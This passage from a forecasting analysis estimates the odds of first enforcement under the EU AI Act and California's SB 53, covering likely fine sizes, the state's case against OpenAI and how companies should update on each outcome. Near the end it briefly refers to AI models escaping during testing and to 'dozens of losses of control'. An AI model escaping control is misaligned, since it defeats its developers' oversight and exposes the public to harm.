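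The estimate is no higher than 70 percent because the Commission has become more confident about punishing poor risk assessments. It fined both Temu and AliExpress for them, though the fines could still be overturned. In December it also accused Meta of failing to "properly assess" the severity of the risk from scam advertisements, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*.

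The first fine has only about an even chance of falling on one of the largest developers, because regulators could fine a small provider for a missing summary more quickly and without drawing threats from Washington.

A fine would most likely be around 2 percent of the legal maximum, between the 1 percent typical of several first fines and the 7 percent for the two Chinese marketplaces. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €12 million. A much larger fine is possible for a false answer, as Facebook's fine in 2017 was over a third of the maximum for that offence. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1 percent of turnover for failing to answer requests or grant access, but Article 101, as published by ai-act-law.eu, sets the same 3 percent limit for all four kinds of failure.

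The first fine under the AI Act may go to the maker of a "nudification" app rather than a model provider. Since 2 December the Act has banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. The Brussels Times reports that national authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, so a national authority could fine an app maker well before the Commission fines a model provider. Companies would learn little from such a fine about how the Commission treats safety testing.

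### What California will probably do

The end of 2027 falls 24 months after SB 53 took effect. The corrected shares for that interval are 57 percent with France and 43 percent with Ireland, which gives a starting probability of 50 percent and odds of 1. Four adjustments follow:

- The Attorney General has brought no public case under SB 53 in eleven months, and apparently left it out of the obvious one (× 0.3).
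- Perhaps a dozen companies are large enough to face its penalties, so there are few breaches to find (× 0.5).
- Legislators may amend the law in 2027, and the appeal over AB 2013 could undermine its publication duties (× 0.7).
- The OpenAI case will give his office internal documents that could support a claim (× 1.2).

The result is odds of 0.13, or a probability of 11 percent. The state is more likely, at about 25 percent, to file a lawsuit under SB 53 or add an SB 53 claim to the existing case without obtaining a penalty by then.

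The OpenAI case will move slowly. OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the claims as legally inadequate before anyone examines the evidence, and judges usually decide such requests within a year. A trial judgment takes far longer. California sued Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh in 2016 and got its trial judgment in 2020. The chance of a trial judgment against OpenAI by the end of 2027 is about 2 percent.

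A settlement is plausible because OpenAI has already made many of the changes the state wants and has told the Associated Press it will keep cooperating with Attorney General Bonta's office. Under a settlement, a judge could make the August safeguards binding, OpenAI could avoid making its internal messages public, and Bonta could announce a victory.

But neither side has much reason to hurry. The California Attorney General's Office wrote in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". An office that has taken that position will want more than a promise to continue existing safeguards. OpenAI also has to consider that the other states investigating its agents might demand whatever terms California gets.

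### How published forecasts compare

Outside forecasts are vague or address other questions. In August the law firm Wilson Sonsini called the AI Office's use of its powers "difficult to predict". Christoph wrote in May that the first months would shape how seriously providers took the Code of Practice. He noted that the Commission fined no one in the first year of the Digital Services Act, which is consistent with the low estimate for August 2027.

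Edwin Weijdema's prediction that orders will outnumber major fines in the first year is easier to check. According to Help Net Security, he compared the AI Act to the early years of GDPR and the EU's cybersecurity law NIS2. He is probably right that an order is more likely than a fine, with a chance of about 8 percent against 5 percent. But there is a nearly 90 percent chance of neither by August 2027, in which case his prediction will fail because both counts will be zero.

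The only prediction market on enforcement, Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, put the chance of action against a frontier lab in 2026 at 63 percent in May. The market is thinly traded and uses play money. Its rules count any publicly announced formal request for information as enforcement, so the figure doesn't measure the chance of penalties. The August requests probably met that test, even if no penalties follow in 2026.

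In November 2025, 85 Metaculus forecasters gave a 35 percent chance that the Commission would designate a systemic-risk model by the end of the year (*Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model*, 2025). This forecast also isn't about enforcement, because a designation decides which duties apply to a model and doesn't impose a penalty.

The European Commission will probably agree on changes with a provider before it fines one. The most useful outside evidence is its own guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, where it calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says it will, if anything, intensify them after August 2026. It reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

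### What companies should infer from each first outcome

The earlier model ended with companies assigning a 0.66 probability to the Commission being an active regulator. In that model, an active regulator punishes a public lapse with probability 0.6 and a passive one with probability 0.1. The table applies the model to several possible first outcomes. The second column gives a judgment of how many times more likely each outcome is under an active regulator than under a passive one.

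| First outcome | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the Commission is active | Chance of action on the next similar lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (position in December 2026) | – | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Silence until August 2027 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Fine for a bad answer to a request | 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Commitment that repeats existing safeguards | 1 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Commitment that costs the provider something | 3 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
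| Order restricting a model | 10 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Fine that a court later annuls | 4 | 0.89 | 0.54, before allowing for the courts |

If no evaluation, proceedings, order or fine is announced by August 2027, expectations of enforcement would fall only moderately, and a company should be careful about assuming it will not be fined for past breaches. The procedural regulation gives the European Commission five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and every request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A breach that ended in August 2026 could therefore lead to a fine as late as August 2036, or later if a court case suspends the period. At a 12 percent discount rate, though, a fine ten years away costs a company less than a third of its nominal value today.

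A fine for giving the AI Office a misleading answer would teach companies to check what they tell it. They would have strong reason to expect a fine for the next misleading answer, but much weaker reason to expect one for a careless risk assessment. The safety benefit would be indirect, since a company that runs poor tests would have to admit it or risk a fine.

Lawyers may respond by making every answer shorter and vaguer. Article 101 also covers incomplete answers, so the Commission could discourage this by fining a company for leaving something out.

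A negotiated commitment is the hardest outcome to interpret. If OpenAI only promised to keep the monitoring it already has, other companies should not change their expectations. Christoph makes a similar point about vague assurances that bind nobody. A commitment to let outside experts test every major model before release, with the power to delay the release, would give companies reason to change their expectations.

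The Commission can reopen a case it closed with commitments if the provider breaks them, or if it closed the case because of misleading information. Competitors should therefore look for a measurable promise in the commitments and a way to check it, because the Commission would otherwise struggle to prove a breach.

An order restricting a model would be the strongest signal, because the Commission would face angry users, an immediate court challenge and probably a reaction from Washington. The AI Act's articles on models don't mention emergency orders, but the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach.

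A provider would probably argue that a procedural regulation cannot create such a drastic power. There is about a 2 percent chance that the Commission uses it by August 2027, and most of that chance depends on another serious incident. If the Commission did use it, companies would learn how it behaves in an emergency, but they could still reasonably expect slow correspondence after a smaller lapse.

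A fine that a court later annuls would first teach companies that the Commission is willing to punish and then, years later, that its fines may not last. Suppose companies now expect three out of four fines to survive in court, and would expect only one out of two to survive after an annulment. If they put the chance of a fine for the next lapse at 0.54, the chance of a lasting one would be 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27. After a year without a decision, they would put the chance of a fine at 0.36, and the chance of a lasting one would be 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27. On these figures, losing the first case would leave deterrence no stronger than a year without a decision, although the fine would have deterred companies while the appeal was pending.

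The reason for the annulment would matter as much as the result. If judges found that the Commission had not properly explained why a provider was negligent, the Commission could write a better decision, as Luxembourg is trying to do with Amazon. A ruling that the Act does not cover models in testing would be much worse for the Commission.

According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If a court ruled that the AI Act did not apply even after such an escape, developers would have little to fear from the Act over an escape during a test, however active they thought the Commission was.

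### Dates to watch

Several dates in the next nine months should change these estimates.

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 or later | OpenAI's first response in the California case | Whether it tries to have the nuisance claim dismissed |
| End of December 2026 | ChatGPT must meet its extra DSA duties | Whether the Commission uses the DSA instead of the AI Act |
| From 1 January 2027 | California's annual incident summaries begin | Whether the total is above zero |
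| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | A first report or case under another state's law |
| 4 January 2027 | New terms begin for California's governor and attorney general | Whether the state adds an SB 53 claim |
| 25 January 2027 | US hearings on proposed tariffs begin | Any link between the EU's tariff rate and its digital fines |
| Early February 2027 | Six months of AI Act enforcement | A formal evaluation or fine proceedings |
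| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply | Requests or fines over older models |

OpenAI's response is due 30 days after the state formally serves the complaint, but parties often agree to extend the deadline. If OpenAI challenges only the nuisance claim, it may expect the claim about misleading statements to survive, which would make a settlement more likely.

OpenAI told The Irish Times that it was preparing to meet the DSA's additional requirements (*ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). A DSA case about ChatGPT might take staff and attention away from an AI Act case, or produce evidence for one.

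If California's first summary shows no incident reports after a year with dozens of losses of control, the state would be more likely to amend the law than to impose a penalty. The Attorney General must also publish a count of reports from employees, and a high number would be a better sign that a case is coming.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Its definition of an incident has the same gap as California's. Even so, having a second state with its own enforcer reduces the risk that a developer escapes enforcement because one attorney general is too busy to act.

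August 2027 will be the most informative date for predicting whether the Commission will fine a provider. The chance of a fine by the end of 2028 is 45 percent, but it rises to about 65 percent if the Commission has opened fine proceedings against any provider by August 2027 and falls to about 30 percent if it has not. The transitional period also ends that month, so providers whose only models predate August 2025 will lose an excuse, and some of them may be easy first targets.

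The important court rulings have no fixed dates. If the Ninth Circuit rules against California's training-data law on free speech grounds, the chance of a penalty under SB 53 would fall by roughly half. The EU General Court's judgment on X's €120 million fine will show how much evidence EU judges expect from a new digital regulator. If they uphold the fine, the AI Office will have a court-tested model for its first decision, at least for a breach visible from outside the company.
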